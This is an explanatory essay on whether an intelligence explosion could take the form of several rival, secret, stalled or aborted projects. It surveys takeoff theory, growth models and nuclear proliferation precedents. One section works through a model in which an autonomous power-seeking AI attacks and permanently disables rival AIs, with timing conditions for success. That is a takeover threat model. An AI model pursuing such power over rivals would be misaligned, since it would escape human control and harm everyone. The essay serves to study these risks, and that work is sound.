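# Could an intelligence explosion come as several separate, secret or failed attempts?

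## What the claim says and where it comes from

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do so much of the work of improving AI that progress speeds up sharply. The driver is recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which each AI system helps build a better one. People usually picture a single event with one starting point that changes the whole world. A rival claim is that different projects could make several attempts at different times. Some might be secret, some might be stopped or fail, and all would be hard to bring under one authority. This claim has no established name, and its parts come from several writers who were mostly arguing about something else.

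### One machine, one event

The statistician I. J. Good gave the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

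The philosopher David Chalmers restates the core of Good's argument as a chain in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. This requires a little more than Good's definition guarantees, because a machine could be better than every human at designing machines and still be unable to design one better than itself, or the improvements could shrink with each generation.

The premises also leave open how many such machines there are. They would hold if five laboratories owned one each, and only the words "the first" in the conclusion refer to a single machine. Good gave no figure for the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to its successor. If it were a day, outsiders would see a single event, but if it were a year, other projects would have plenty of time to start their own.

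In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) added the idea that the explosion would be fast. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, he reasoned, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out possibilities in their heads. Minds that did this much faster still would leave people roughly where animals are now. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the change that followed might sweep away the old rules "in the blink of an eye", and he measured the aftermath in a month or two, or a day or two. He also thought the event that set it off might surprise even the researchers responsible.

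Even in this essay, Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become "awake", large networks, very close links between people and computers, and biology. He also argued that banning such work merely ensures that someone else gets there first, which assumes more than one competitor. But the competitors matter in the essay only as the reason nobody can prevent the event.

Five years later, in *Singularity*, a message to a mailing list, Vinge (1998) set out the alternatives more explicitly: no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. Takeoff is the passage, at any speed, from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In his notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), he wrote that a soft takeoff takes years and that people may dispute exactly when it began and ended. In 1998 he bet on a very hard takeoff arising from finely distributed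 computer systems. He ranked second the possibility that there would be no singularity because engineers would never learn to manage the complexity of their software.

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, separates several notions about AI takeoff that he calls "importantly distinct". A takeoff is fast if it proceeds very rapidly, discontinuous if it goes much faster than some extrapolation from history would have predicted, and concentrated if it leaves one actor or group with much more powerful AI than anyone else. He defines an intelligence explosion by its cause, which is AI-driven feedback loops that produce explosive growth in the best systems, at least for a while. He reserves "recursive self-improvement" for the narrower case of one particular system that repeatedly improves itself. A takeoff could be fast and yet continue earlier trends, with no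 actor far ahead and no feedback loop behind it. Feedback loops can also peter out, so anyone who expects an explosion needs to explain why this one would not.

Good argued for feedback, and Vinge added that the result would be fast and discontinuous. Neither argued for concentration, the claim that the explosion happens once and in one place. Someone who holds the rival view can therefore accept the feedback, and even much of the speed, and dispute only the concentration.

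### Early versions of the rival view

Another science-fiction writer, Bruce Sterling, gave an early statement of that dispute in *The Singularity* (2004), a talk to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. Stewart Brand's summary of the talk, *Bruce Sterling* (2004), paraphrases Vinge's singularity as an event that would come relatively soon and be sudden and irrevocable, which fits the 1993 essay well enough. Sterling called this an end-of-history notion that was showing its age. If some kind of singularity did arrive, he expected different ones to keep coming "on different schedules". He thought the process would be messy and the people living in it would find most things banal.

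That is less than the full rival claim. Sterling was talking about technology in general, and his three past examples of singularity-like events were the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses. His plural may well have referred to successive upheavals in different fields, whereas the claim about AI requires several projects pursuing the same goal. Brand's summary doesn't mention secret or abandoned attempts. Sterling did list some ways to slow a runaway technology: a Nobel prize for restraint, commercialisation that strips science of its prestige, or, once a few cities lay in ruins, a world government that hunted down suspect technologists. But these would slow a whole field, which is different from one developer giving up on one project.

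Secrecy and breakdown had come up six years earlier. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and that thirteen did and Vinge answered them. One of the thirteen was the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, whose short comment the physicist Michael Nielsen (1998) quoted in full in *Singularity*. Benford thought that most of humanity would take no part, and might be barely aware of it if a small segment took off "beyond view". He also expected what he called a resistive term. Because nothing works perfectly, glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt the breakaway. The group would also still need everyone else for its physical needs.

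Vinge disagreed on that last point, since superhuman beings would plausibly soon have their own infrastructure. Nielsen objected more strongly to the rest. He wrote that a superintelligence might overcome every resistive term, and that an interruption might only be temporary, in which case he asked what would stop the rest of humanity from following. He meant this as an objection, but it can also be read as a reason to expect more than one attempt, because a breakaway that stops for a while gives others time to catch up. Nielsen did take from Benford's comment the point that the timescales for an individual and for a larger group need not coincide, and that each needs its own argument. A takeoff could therefore last weeks inside one laboratory and years across the world, and an insider and an outsider could disagree about whether it was sudden and both be right.

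Vinge gave a vivid early picture of rival attempts in his reply to Anders Sandberg, another of the commenters. He imagined two states with military programmes to build a superintelligence, both convinced that whoever got there first would win for good. Much of the work is secret, and each state spies on the other with better and better technology. Neither stops, and the race shrinks to a last few hours in which both take very big chances. Vinge thought this might be a real extinction event.

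### Four claims in one

An attempt here means one project's effort to have AI do most of its AI research, so that progress speeds up further progress. The rival view is that there are several attempts, that they are incompatible, that some are secret, and that some stall or are aborted. Any of these four claims can be true while the others are false. For example, three companies might run open attempts under one treaty and all succeed, or a single government might run the only attempt, in secret, and fail.

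There would be *several attempts* if at least two projects under separate control each handed most of their AI research to AI, even at different times. A company that runs this loop in ten data centres has made only one attempt, and firms that sell competing models don't count while humans still do most of their research. The claim would be false if the first attempt went so far, so quickly, that nobody else could begin, or if governments had already merged all the serious work into one joint project. Carlsmith gives a general reason to expect several attempts: once some actors can build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand the strategic situation, more and more actors will become able to do so, unless someone actively works against it. He doesn't say how long this would take. Lead time is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. If it is longer than the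 leader's entire takeoff, a second attempt may begin too late to matter.

Attempts are *incompatible* when their systems, goals or controls differ so much that nobody can merge the attempts or put them under one set of rules. For example, a state might build a system that obeys only its military command and refuse all inspection, while a company elsewhere builds one whose safety depends on outside inspectors reading everything it does. The state would not accept a rule that suits the company's system. Rivalry alone does not make attempts incompatible, since airlines compete fiercely and still follow common safety rules. If separate projects had converged on similar methods and their owners would accept the same checks, that would be strong evidence against incompatibility. Carlsmith expects substantial variation in the actors' beliefs, values and incentives if they don't coordinate. But he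 also notes that the safety-relevant properties of their systems can be correlated even without coordination, for instance because alignment turns out to be easy or hard for everyone.

*Secret attempts.* A developer can run an attempt entirely through internal deployment, which means using an AI system inside the company, with or without a public release. The attempt is secret if the people who would want to respond do not know that AI now does most of the research there. A project may be secret from the public but well known to a rival's spies, as in Vinge's story of the two states. An overlooked attempt is different, because nobody has to hide it. Vinge thought that one route, the amplification of human intelligence, could sneak up on the world out of research that did not seem relevant to the public. Secrecy is the hardest of the four claims to refute, since a perfectly kept secret leaves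 no trace. The best available test is to check indirectly, by asking whether outsiders reliably notice large AI projects early and whether the signs that reveal those projects would still be there once AI did the research.

*Stalled and aborted attempts.* The two words cover different causes. A stalled attempt slows by itself, through diminishing returns or a shortage of compute, data or experiments. An aborted attempt is one that its developer, a government or a rival stops before it reaches its aim. Vinge offered a possible mechanism for a stall in 1998, half as a joke, under the name "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Suppose that the best achievable effectiveness of software, *S*, grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, *H*:

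*S* = *k* log *H*

where *k* is a constant. Each doubling of the hardware then adds the same fixed amount, *k* log 2, to the software. Hardware that grows exponentially gives software that improves along a straight line, with no explosion. Vinge did not assert that this was true, and he admitted that he had no quantitative meaning for "effectiveness". It does show what a stall would look like from inside: AI does most of the research, the machines keep getting bigger, and the gain per turn of the loop fails to rise.

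An attempt is aborted only if somebody ends it while it is under way. A delayed product launch would not qualify, and neither would a pause in a project where humans still did most of the research. This part of the claim would be false if every attempt that began reached its aim. Vinge's argument against bans applies to aborts too. If the competitive advantage is as large as he believed, stopping one attempt makes room for the next and doesn't settle the matter.

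### Several attempts, one winner

None of this determines who ends up in control. The outcome is called unipolar if a single actor holds the most powerful AI and multipolar if several do, however many attempts led to it.

In a hypothetical case with three companies, the first starts its attempt in January, and each turn of its loop takes one month and doubles the capability of its AI. The second starts in April, but its board halts the work in May. The third starts in July, from the level at which the first began and at the same monthly pace. By then the first has completed six doublings, so its AI is 64 times as capable as the third's by this measure, and the ratio stays at 64 as long as both keep doubling. Although there have been three attempts, one of them aborted, the first company may still have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world.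 If it used that lead to put itself permanently on top, it would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order. Bostrom has made the best-known case for expecting one winner. If each turn took six months instead of one, the third company would trail by only one doubling when it started in July, and the first would have no obvious way to shut it out.

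## Arguments and models on whether the first project pulls away

Bostrom's case for a single winner depends on how long a takeoff lasts relative to the first project's lead over the second. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he describes a "crossover", the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than its builders'. Progress should speed up from there, because each gain also makes the system better at finding the next one. He sorts takeoffs into fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries), and thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one. If the takeoff lasts days and the nearest rival is months behind, the first project finishes before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, many projects will be going through it at the same time, and if it lasts months, either outcome is possible.

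Bostrom accepts that several projects may be attempting an intelligence explosion. He expects only the first to matter, because he thinks the gaps between projects will be like the years or decades between different countries' first nuclear weapons or rockets. He thinks the winner would probably become a singleton unless the projects join forces beforehand.

### Growth in one place or across the economy

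The economist Robin Hanson, who collected the comments on Vinge's essay, doubts that a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources could go within weeks from being weaker than one person to being able to take over the world. He has disputed this idea since 2008, when he debated it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hanson doesn't deny that machines will eventually do nearly all mental work better than people, or that the economy could then grow much faster.

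Hanson defines intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks, and he thinks a system that does them all well probably needs thousands of good modules. Making it much better would therefore take thousands of separate improvements, which the rest of the world is already looking for. A team that finds one usually sells access to it, which funds the team's next project and lets everyone else build on the result. Using better software to write software doesn't change this if it helps outsiders nearly as much as insiders. A project that kept its discoveries secret would give up the revenue it needs to grow. Hanson compares a project trying to pull away alone to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who hopes to forge "industry" by himself and rule the town with it, when industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

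Yudkowsky answered that past economic growth is a poor guide to an intelligence explosion. That growth came from human brains that stayed much the same while their tools improved, whereas an intelligence explosion would improve the researcher. He also doubted that AI projects would trade what their systems had learned. Systems with different designs store knowledge in different forms, and in 2008 nobody could buy a learned skill and plug it into another AI. A project's gains might therefore not spread even if it made no effort to hide them. Bostrom's book adds that a growing company has to cope with bureaucracy, staff whose interests differ from its own, and leaks of its trade secrets. The parts of an AI system need not have separate interests, so the system might grow large without those problems. None of this persuaded Hanson, who in 2014 still saw no plausible way for one project to out-innovate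 the rest of the world combined.

The development of AI since then fits neither Hanson's nor Yudkowsky's view well. One general training method has improved large language models at many tasks at once, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's separately built modules, and his guess that software might need centuries to rival people now seems much less plausible. But several companies adopted that method within a few years, which is the kind of spread he expected. Trained models are also easy to share, because anyone with the file of numbers that makes up a model can run it on suitable hardware, and some developers publish that file. Yudkowsky's point about incompatible designs still applies to parts of a model, but not to a whole model. People still disagree about whether a project that had automated its own research would continue to sell, publish and leak enough for others to keep up.

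### If the first powerful AI attacked the others

A project can also end up alone by disabling its rivals. Two philosophers gave the name "polarity problem" to the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, and they built a simple model of it. They assume AI systems that act on their own, seek power and would gain from putting every rival permanently out of action. Takeoff takes the same time, *TT*, for each system, and the follower begins it later by a lag, *LT*. After its takeoff the leader needs an attack time, *AT*, to plan and carry out an attack. The follower needs a defence time, *DT*, to make itself safe from one. The leader can strike at *TT* + *AT*, and the follower is safe from *LT* + *TT* + *DT* onwards, so the leader wins if

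*AT* < *LT* + *DT*

Takeoff time appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. This is surprising because takeoff speed decides nearly everything in Bostrom's argument. If the lag is three months and the defence takes one, an attack that takes two months succeeds and one that takes five comes too late, whether the takeoff lasts a week or five years. Speed could still matter indirectly, for example if a faster takeoff gives the leader an AI that plans attacks more quickly.

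Because the follower is behind, it must be quicker at defence than the leader is at attack to survive. The philosophers think it is fairly likely to be too slow. Work on cybersecurity suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, because they need only one overlooked weakness, but heavy investment may shift the balance towards defence.

The advantage shrinks if the systems are unsure of their position. A leader that expects to suffer for a failed attack has a reason to hold back, and an AI that doesn't know whether it is first has a reason to build defences before anything else. With ten rivals, an attacker must divide its effort and defeat all ten. The model leaves out bargaining, assuming that a weaker AI could not rely on a stronger one to keep its word. This assumption is open to challenge if the systems can make agreements they cannot break.

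Most of the result depends on the assumption that the leading system would attack if it could. A company whose AI does what it is told may not want to destroy its competitors' data centres, and a government would have to weigh the risk of war. The model also allows for several attempts. If the leader strikes during the follower's takeoff, there have been two attempts, and the follower's was aborted.

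### A society of agents is a different claim

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also reject the idea of a single event and call the coming explosion "plural", but in a different sense. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, came from new ways for minds to work together, and that AI will continue the series. In their own study, reasoning models, which produce a long chain of working before they answer, generated something like a debate between several viewpoints, and strengthening that debate made the models more accurate on hard problems. On a larger scale, Evans and colleagues expect billions of people and many more AI agents to work in changing combinations, under institutions with checks and balances.

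Here the plural refers to the minds that take part, not the projects that own them. A million agents inside one company would still be a single attempt, while three rival companies with one monolithic system each would make three. Evans and colleagues weaken the assumption that the most capable AI must be one agent with one will, an assumption that perhaps makes a singleton too easy to imagine. But a debate inside one model's reasoning is evidence about how models solve problems, not about how soon a second developer will catch up with the first.

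### What a three-month lead is worth

The philosopher Toby Ord works out the growth side of the problem in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026); Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He starts from an equation common in recent models of AI progress:

*dA*/*dt* = *kA*ʳ

Here *A* is some measure of the AI's capability, *t* is time and *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* determines how strongly present capability feeds back into progress. If *r* = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling of *A* takes the same time. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve approaches a vertical asymptote, a date before which *A* would pass every finite value. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The equation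 must stop fitting before that date, but it could first fit well over a very large range of capability.

If a follower takes exactly the same path as the leader, three months behind, the lead in time stays at three months, but the lead in capability depends on *r*. The following illustrative figures are calculated from the equation and are not Ord's own.

| *r* | Growth | Leader's capability divided by the follower's |
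|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Slowing | 1.78 at month 12 and 1.31 at month 24, counting from the start of growth |
| 1 | Exponential, doubling every four months | 1.68 at all times |
| 1.5 | Towards an asymptote | 1.56 twelve months before it, 4 at three months and 16 at one month |

In the exponential case, three months is three quarters of a doubling time, so the leader is 2^0.75, or about 1.68, times as capable as the follower. For *r* = 1.5, capability is proportional to the inverse square of the time left before the asymptote. When the leader has *m* months left, the follower has *m* + 3, so the ratio of their capabilities is ((*m* + 3)/*m*)². For *r* = 0.5, capability starts from zero and grows with the square of the time elapsed, so the ratio is (*t*/(*t* − 3))², where *t* is the number of months since the leader started.

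A year before the asymptote, the leader with *r* = 1.5 is less far ahead than the leader with exponential growth, so someone who measured only the gap at that moment would rank the two cases wrongly. The absolute difference between the projects is also a sensible measure. With *r* = 0.5, it more than doubles between months 12 and 24, even though the ratio falls. Ord warns that the same progress can look exponential on one reasonable scale and linear on another. Chess programs' progress, for example, looks exponential when measured by their odds of winning and linear when measured by their ratings. A ratio of 16 therefore doesn't mean that the leader's AI is sixteen times as useful in a conflict.

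He does expect the feedback loop to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. How long the gap would last depends on where growth stops. He lists possible ceilings well short of perfect intelligence, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. If the growth with *r* = 1.5 hit a ceiling one month before the asymptote, the leader would be 16 times ahead of the follower when it reached that ceiling. The follower would draw level three months later. The leader would have been at least four times ahead for four months. In the terms of the polarity problem, the leader would have to complete its attack in about that time or lose its best chance.

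### Generation time

The equation treats growth as smooth, but a developer improves its AI in steps. Ord shows that this changes the condition for a vertical asymptote. If every generation takes the same time, only finitely many steps fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount, so there can be no asymptote however large the steps become. An asymptote requires both that generation times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite and that the gains add up without limit.

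An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord discusses, meets the condition. In it, AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. If the *n*th generation instead took 1/*n* as long as the first, the times would not shrink fast enough for the series to finish.

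Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can push generation times close to zero. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but improving pretraining, the long initial phase of training, takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. He therefore expects growth that is faster than exponential for a while but has no asymptote. In his sketch, progress is exponential at human speed, accelerates as AI shortens the generations, settles into a much faster exponential at machine speed, and finally levels off. A leader's advantage over an identical follower would then widen during the acceleration, hold steady during the fast exponential and close at the end.

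A three-month lead matters more when each generation of AI takes less time to develop. If a generation takes six months, the leader would have the better system for three months, then the follower would finish its own version and the two would be level for the next three. If a generation takes two weeks, three months is about six generations, and with a doubling in each, the leader would be at least 64 times ahead. Even a plain speed-up makes the lead matter more. Ord gives the example of automation making AI research run ten times as fast without changing the shape of the progress curve. A three-month lead would then contain thirty months of progress at the old pace.

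### Copying, theft and unequal compute

No real follower repeats the leader's path exactly. *Paths to singleton* (Hoffman, 2016) contrasts two ways AI projects might profit from their advances. If a developer makes most of its money by selling its methods or renting out its AI, a rival with enough money can build its own system with the best tools available, and progress spreads much as Hanson expects. If most of the gains stay inside the project, nobody else can buy them. A leader might also switch from the first approach to the second. After growing rich by selling AI, it could stop maximising its income and use all of its AI to improve itself.

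Secrecy would not necessarily preserve the first project's lead. Methods leak, and a rival may avoid dead ends just by learning that something works, even if it doesn't learn how. Hoffman adds that a government or company that saw a singleton coming could spy on the leading project to prevent one. A project could also suddenly gain a lead where there was none if it got a lot of money, legally or by fraud, or if its AI took over other people's computers.

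Stealing the leader's software can start a second attempt level with the first, but the second attempt then falls behind if it has less compute. In a version of the growth model that Ord describes, AI research labour is compute multiplied by the AI's efficiency, so *k* rises with compute. It usually rises less than in proportion, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Suppose, again as an illustration, that *k* grows with the square root of compute and that the leader doubles its AI's efficiency every four months. A thief who copies all of the leader's software but has half its compute doubles its AI's efficiency every 5.7 months. After a year the leader's AI is 1.84 times as efficient as the thief's, which is slightly more than the three-month lead that the theft erased. A follower with four times the leader's compute doubles its AI's efficiency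 every two months, and it makes up a three-month lag in three months without stealing anything. Having more compute may therefore matter more than starting first.

The flow of ideas between projects might even be what keeps the growth going. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

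*R* = *χa*/*σ*

In this formula, *a* is how much a better AI could raise the productivity of further research, *χ* is the share of that gain that remains after testing, training and deployment, and *σ* is how quickly progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to a bigger one in the next development cycle if *R* is above 1, while the effect dies away if *R* is below 1. More money or compute speeds up progress in this model without necessarily changing *R*, so two projects that use the same methods could both be self-amplifying even if one is much larger.

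For a group of laboratories, Burtsev replaces *R* with a table of numbers that gives each laboratory's effect on itself and on every other. The group's overall figure can exceed 1 even if no laboratory's own *R* does. For example, two laboratories that each have an *R* of 0.7 alone and pass gains worth 0.4 to each other reach 1.1 together. If one stops sharing but still reads the other's work, the figure drops back to 0.7, because improvements no longer pass from one laboratory to the other and back.

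In a world like that, Hanson would be right about where the growth happens. A project that went secret to pull ahead would break the loop it depended on. But this holds only while each project is below 1 on its own. A project well above 1 could cut itself off and keep accelerating. Burtsev's model is deliberately minimal, and nobody has measured its quantities in real laboratories, so it shows that a collective explosion is possible but not that it is likely.

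### How an attempt stalls

An attempt stalls if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the AI's ability to find them. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The hardware is fixed and at first runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the AI's efficiency, so the same hardware then runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and the attempt fizzles out. If the second doubling instead takes only 3 papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and all of them together would fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only if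 each doubling needs fewer than twice as many papers as the last.

Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson estimate how many times the quality of AI software doubles each time the total research put into it doubles. Progress accelerates if this return is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. (The return differs from Ord's exponent, although the two cross 1 together.) The central estimate is 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for programs that solve a certain class of logic problem. Their best guess, after allowing for kinds of progress that such figures miss, is roughly 1 to 4.

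That guess comes from years in which compute was growing fast, so researchers could keep running more and bigger experiments. For a project with fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower it to roughly 0.5 to 2. This range includes the threshold of 1, so the data don't show whether a software-only attempt would take off or stall.

The range of that same estimate leaves the outcome of a second attempt just as open, from a close race with the first to hardly getting started before the first is over. Suppose the leader's first doubling takes 30 days and the follower starts on the same path 90 days after the leader. With a return of 0.7, at the low end, the leader's doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The leader is at about five times the follower's level when the follower starts, but less than twice its level by day 300. With a return of 2, at the high end, each doubling takes about 71 per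 cent as long as the last, so the whole series would take 102 days. The follower would then start twelve days before the leader's progress became infinite on paper. In practice, the leader would already have gone as far as real limits allowed when the follower started.

An attempt can also make large gains before it stalls. With a return of 0.7, Eth and Davidson estimate a gain of around thirtyfold in a bit less than a year, perhaps similar to the recent pace of progress, including the contribution of new hardware. Progress would be markedly slower only in later years. The owner of a stalled attempt might therefore have far better AI than it began with, and outsiders who saw only the results might not realise that it had stalled.

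Besides diminishing returns, another possible cause is a shortage of chips for experiments. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and if the tests require big training runs, a million AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for the same chips. Eth and Davidson point out that greater efficiency also reduces the compute that experiments need, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast certain properties of GPT-4 from systems it had trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Some improvements, such as better prompts or better software around a model, need few large experiments.

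Training time is another obstacle, since the most capable systems take months to train. The two authors suggest using part of any gain in training efficiency to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could cut the duration to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for making the next system more powerful. They conclude that training time would more likely delay an explosion than prevent it. These workarounds are plausible, but they are predictions of what very good researchers would think of, and nobody has yet tried to sustain rapid progress for long on fixed hardware. Ord's floor on generation time also applies to them, so shortening training runs can keep the acceleration going only until the runs can get no shorter.

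A stalled attempt could start again. In Burtsev's model, research gets steeply harder as a method approaches its limits, so *R* eventually falls below 1 even if it started well above 1. A major scientific advance can raise those limits and increase *R* again. If a rival makes that advance, the rival may have the next burst of progress.

### Three loops and who controls them

In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe two feedback loops besides AI improving software. AI could design better computer chips, and AI and robots together could build more chip factories. They expect the software loop to come first, because the work is entirely virtual, delays are short and AI companies can themselves generate all the data needed to automate it. They expect chip design to follow and production to come last, because production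 involves physical work of every kind.

Each row of the table below adds a loop to those above it. The table gives room for improvement in powers of ten of effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware.

| Loops at work | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement | Who would hold power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new AI, about 3 months | About 50% | About 12 | Owners of existing chips and algorithms, most likely in the US, and possibly one company |
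| Software and chip technology | Many months to fit out factories and print chips | About 75% | About 18 | Also the chip supply chain in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years to build factories | About 90% | About 23 with energy captured on Earth | Also mining, construction and energy, with a larger role for China and the Gulf states |

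Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call these numbers very rough, and the chances don't account for regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. The pattern matters more than the exact values. A single company could run the type of explosion that could happen most suddenly, while the type most likely to accelerate needs the cooperation, or at least the products, of many countries.

One of their scenarios comes close to several explosions at different times. In this "bumpy" scenario, a rapid software explosion slows after a gain of about a thousandfold. Explosions driven by chip technology or by the whole industrial base come later and start somewhat slowly. During the slow period, rivals could reach the same software plateau, and the next stage might favour a country that can build factories quickly over the company that won the software stage. In their "rapid" scenario, the software explosion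 gains a millionfold or more and leads to inventions that shorten the delays in making chips. The later stages then begin before any noticeable slowdown, and the early leader has a good chance of carrying its advantage into them. They find both scenarios fairly plausible and don't say how likely either is.

A leader stuck on a plateau could still use its AI to earn money, buy up chips and sign exclusive contracts with suppliers. Broadly distributed power in the later stages therefore depends partly on chip makers and their governments refusing such deals.

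### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

The models so far ask what would happen after AI had taken over nearly all of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the feedback is already. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI is enough to speed up progress in AI without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Their measure is elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1 per cent. Acceleration requires

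*e*₁ + *e*₂ × *e*₃ > 1

where *e*₁ is the effect that better algorithms have directly on the discovery of still better ones, *e*₂ is the effect of AI capability on that discovery, and *e*₃ is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability. In ordinary industries, from farming to semiconductors, the counterpart of *e*₁ is well below 1, and keeping up steady progress has taken more and more researchers. The product *e*₂ × *e*₃ is the loop that AI adds. Because it is a product, one weak link is enough to spoil it. With made-up values of 0.4 for *e*₁, 0.8 for *e*₂ and 0.5 for *e*₃, the total is 0.8 and growth fades. If AI became so much more useful in research that *e*₂ rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and growth would speed up.

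The values can also fall again. If AI lacks the judgement to choose good research questions, human researchers become the bottleneck and *e*₂ drops. A shortage of chips for experiments or for running the AI researchers could also lower *e*₂, while a shortage of data or training compute would directly limit AI capability. An acceleration could then be short-lived. Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI might become very good at optimising AI without improving as much at the many other tasks that matter in the economy. A company could then have an intelligence explosion in its laboratory and still lack the skills in persuasion, engineering or strategy needed for a decisive strategic advantage.

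They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale. On their calibration, the loop becomes self-sustaining if one extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the figure has been around 9 per cent since coding agents arrived. By this estimate, nobody's AI research is accelerating self-sustainingly yet, but the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

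It would be unwise to rely on the gap between 9 and 15. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They list several bottlenecks that could cut an acceleration short, but they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

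The estimate is also not specific to any one company. If the usefulness of AI in research depends mostly on its general capability, developers a few months apart would cross the threshold a few months apart, so there could be several attempts. If it depends more on private tools and data, one developer could be well past 15 per cent while its rivals are still at 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish figures that would help distinguish these cases, including how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data and compute, and what share of their technical advances AI produces.

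## What earlier secret and failed technology programmes show

The growth models allow a wide range of outcomes, and nobody has yet observed an intelligence explosion to check them against. The closest precedents are the programmes governments ran when they thought a new technology would give its owner great power. People did all the research in those programmes, so none was an attempt in the sense defined earlier. They are still evidence about how many actors try to develop such a technology, whether they can hide the effort and how often they give up.

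### How many states tried to build the bomb

The best data are on nuclear weapons. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries known to have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Of these, 17 launched a programme and ten acquired deliverable weapons. Another version of Bleek's summary gives 16 launched programmes, so the share that never produced a weapon is either 7 in 17 or 6 in 16, around 40 per cent. Of all 31 countries that at least explored a programme, 21, or about two thirds, ended up without a weapon.

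Not all of those countries failed. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* uses the same dataset and counts a country as pursuing nuclear weapons if it has an active programme to acquire them or to be able to build them at short notice. A state that only wanted the ability to build them could therefore succeed without ever owning one. To count as possessing nuclear weapons, a country must have a device it can deliver, but it need not have tested one. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine don't count because they never had operational control of the weapons the Soviet Union left on their soil.

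In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, MIT political scientist Vipin Narang distinguishes four ways states pursue nuclear weapons. Sprinters build the bomb openly and as fast as they can, while hiders work in secret. Sheltered pursuers rely on a great power to protect them while they work. Hedgers deliberately stop short of a weapon but cut the time they would need to build one. Switzer (2024), reviewing Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb*, reports that ten states tried to build the bomb in secret and only South Africa succeeded. In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, Narang says that most hiders get caught, and gives as examples Libya, Iraq and Syria, where Israeli jets bombed a reactor in 2007.

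The rate of one success in ten depends on which states count as hiders. The history website Bunk describes Israel as secretly building a bomb in 1967, but Narang classes Israel as a case of sheltered pursuit, because the United States could have stopped it and chose not to. Including Israel would make the rate two in eleven. Either way, the other nine hiders, which had to hide from the great powers as well as from the public, failed.

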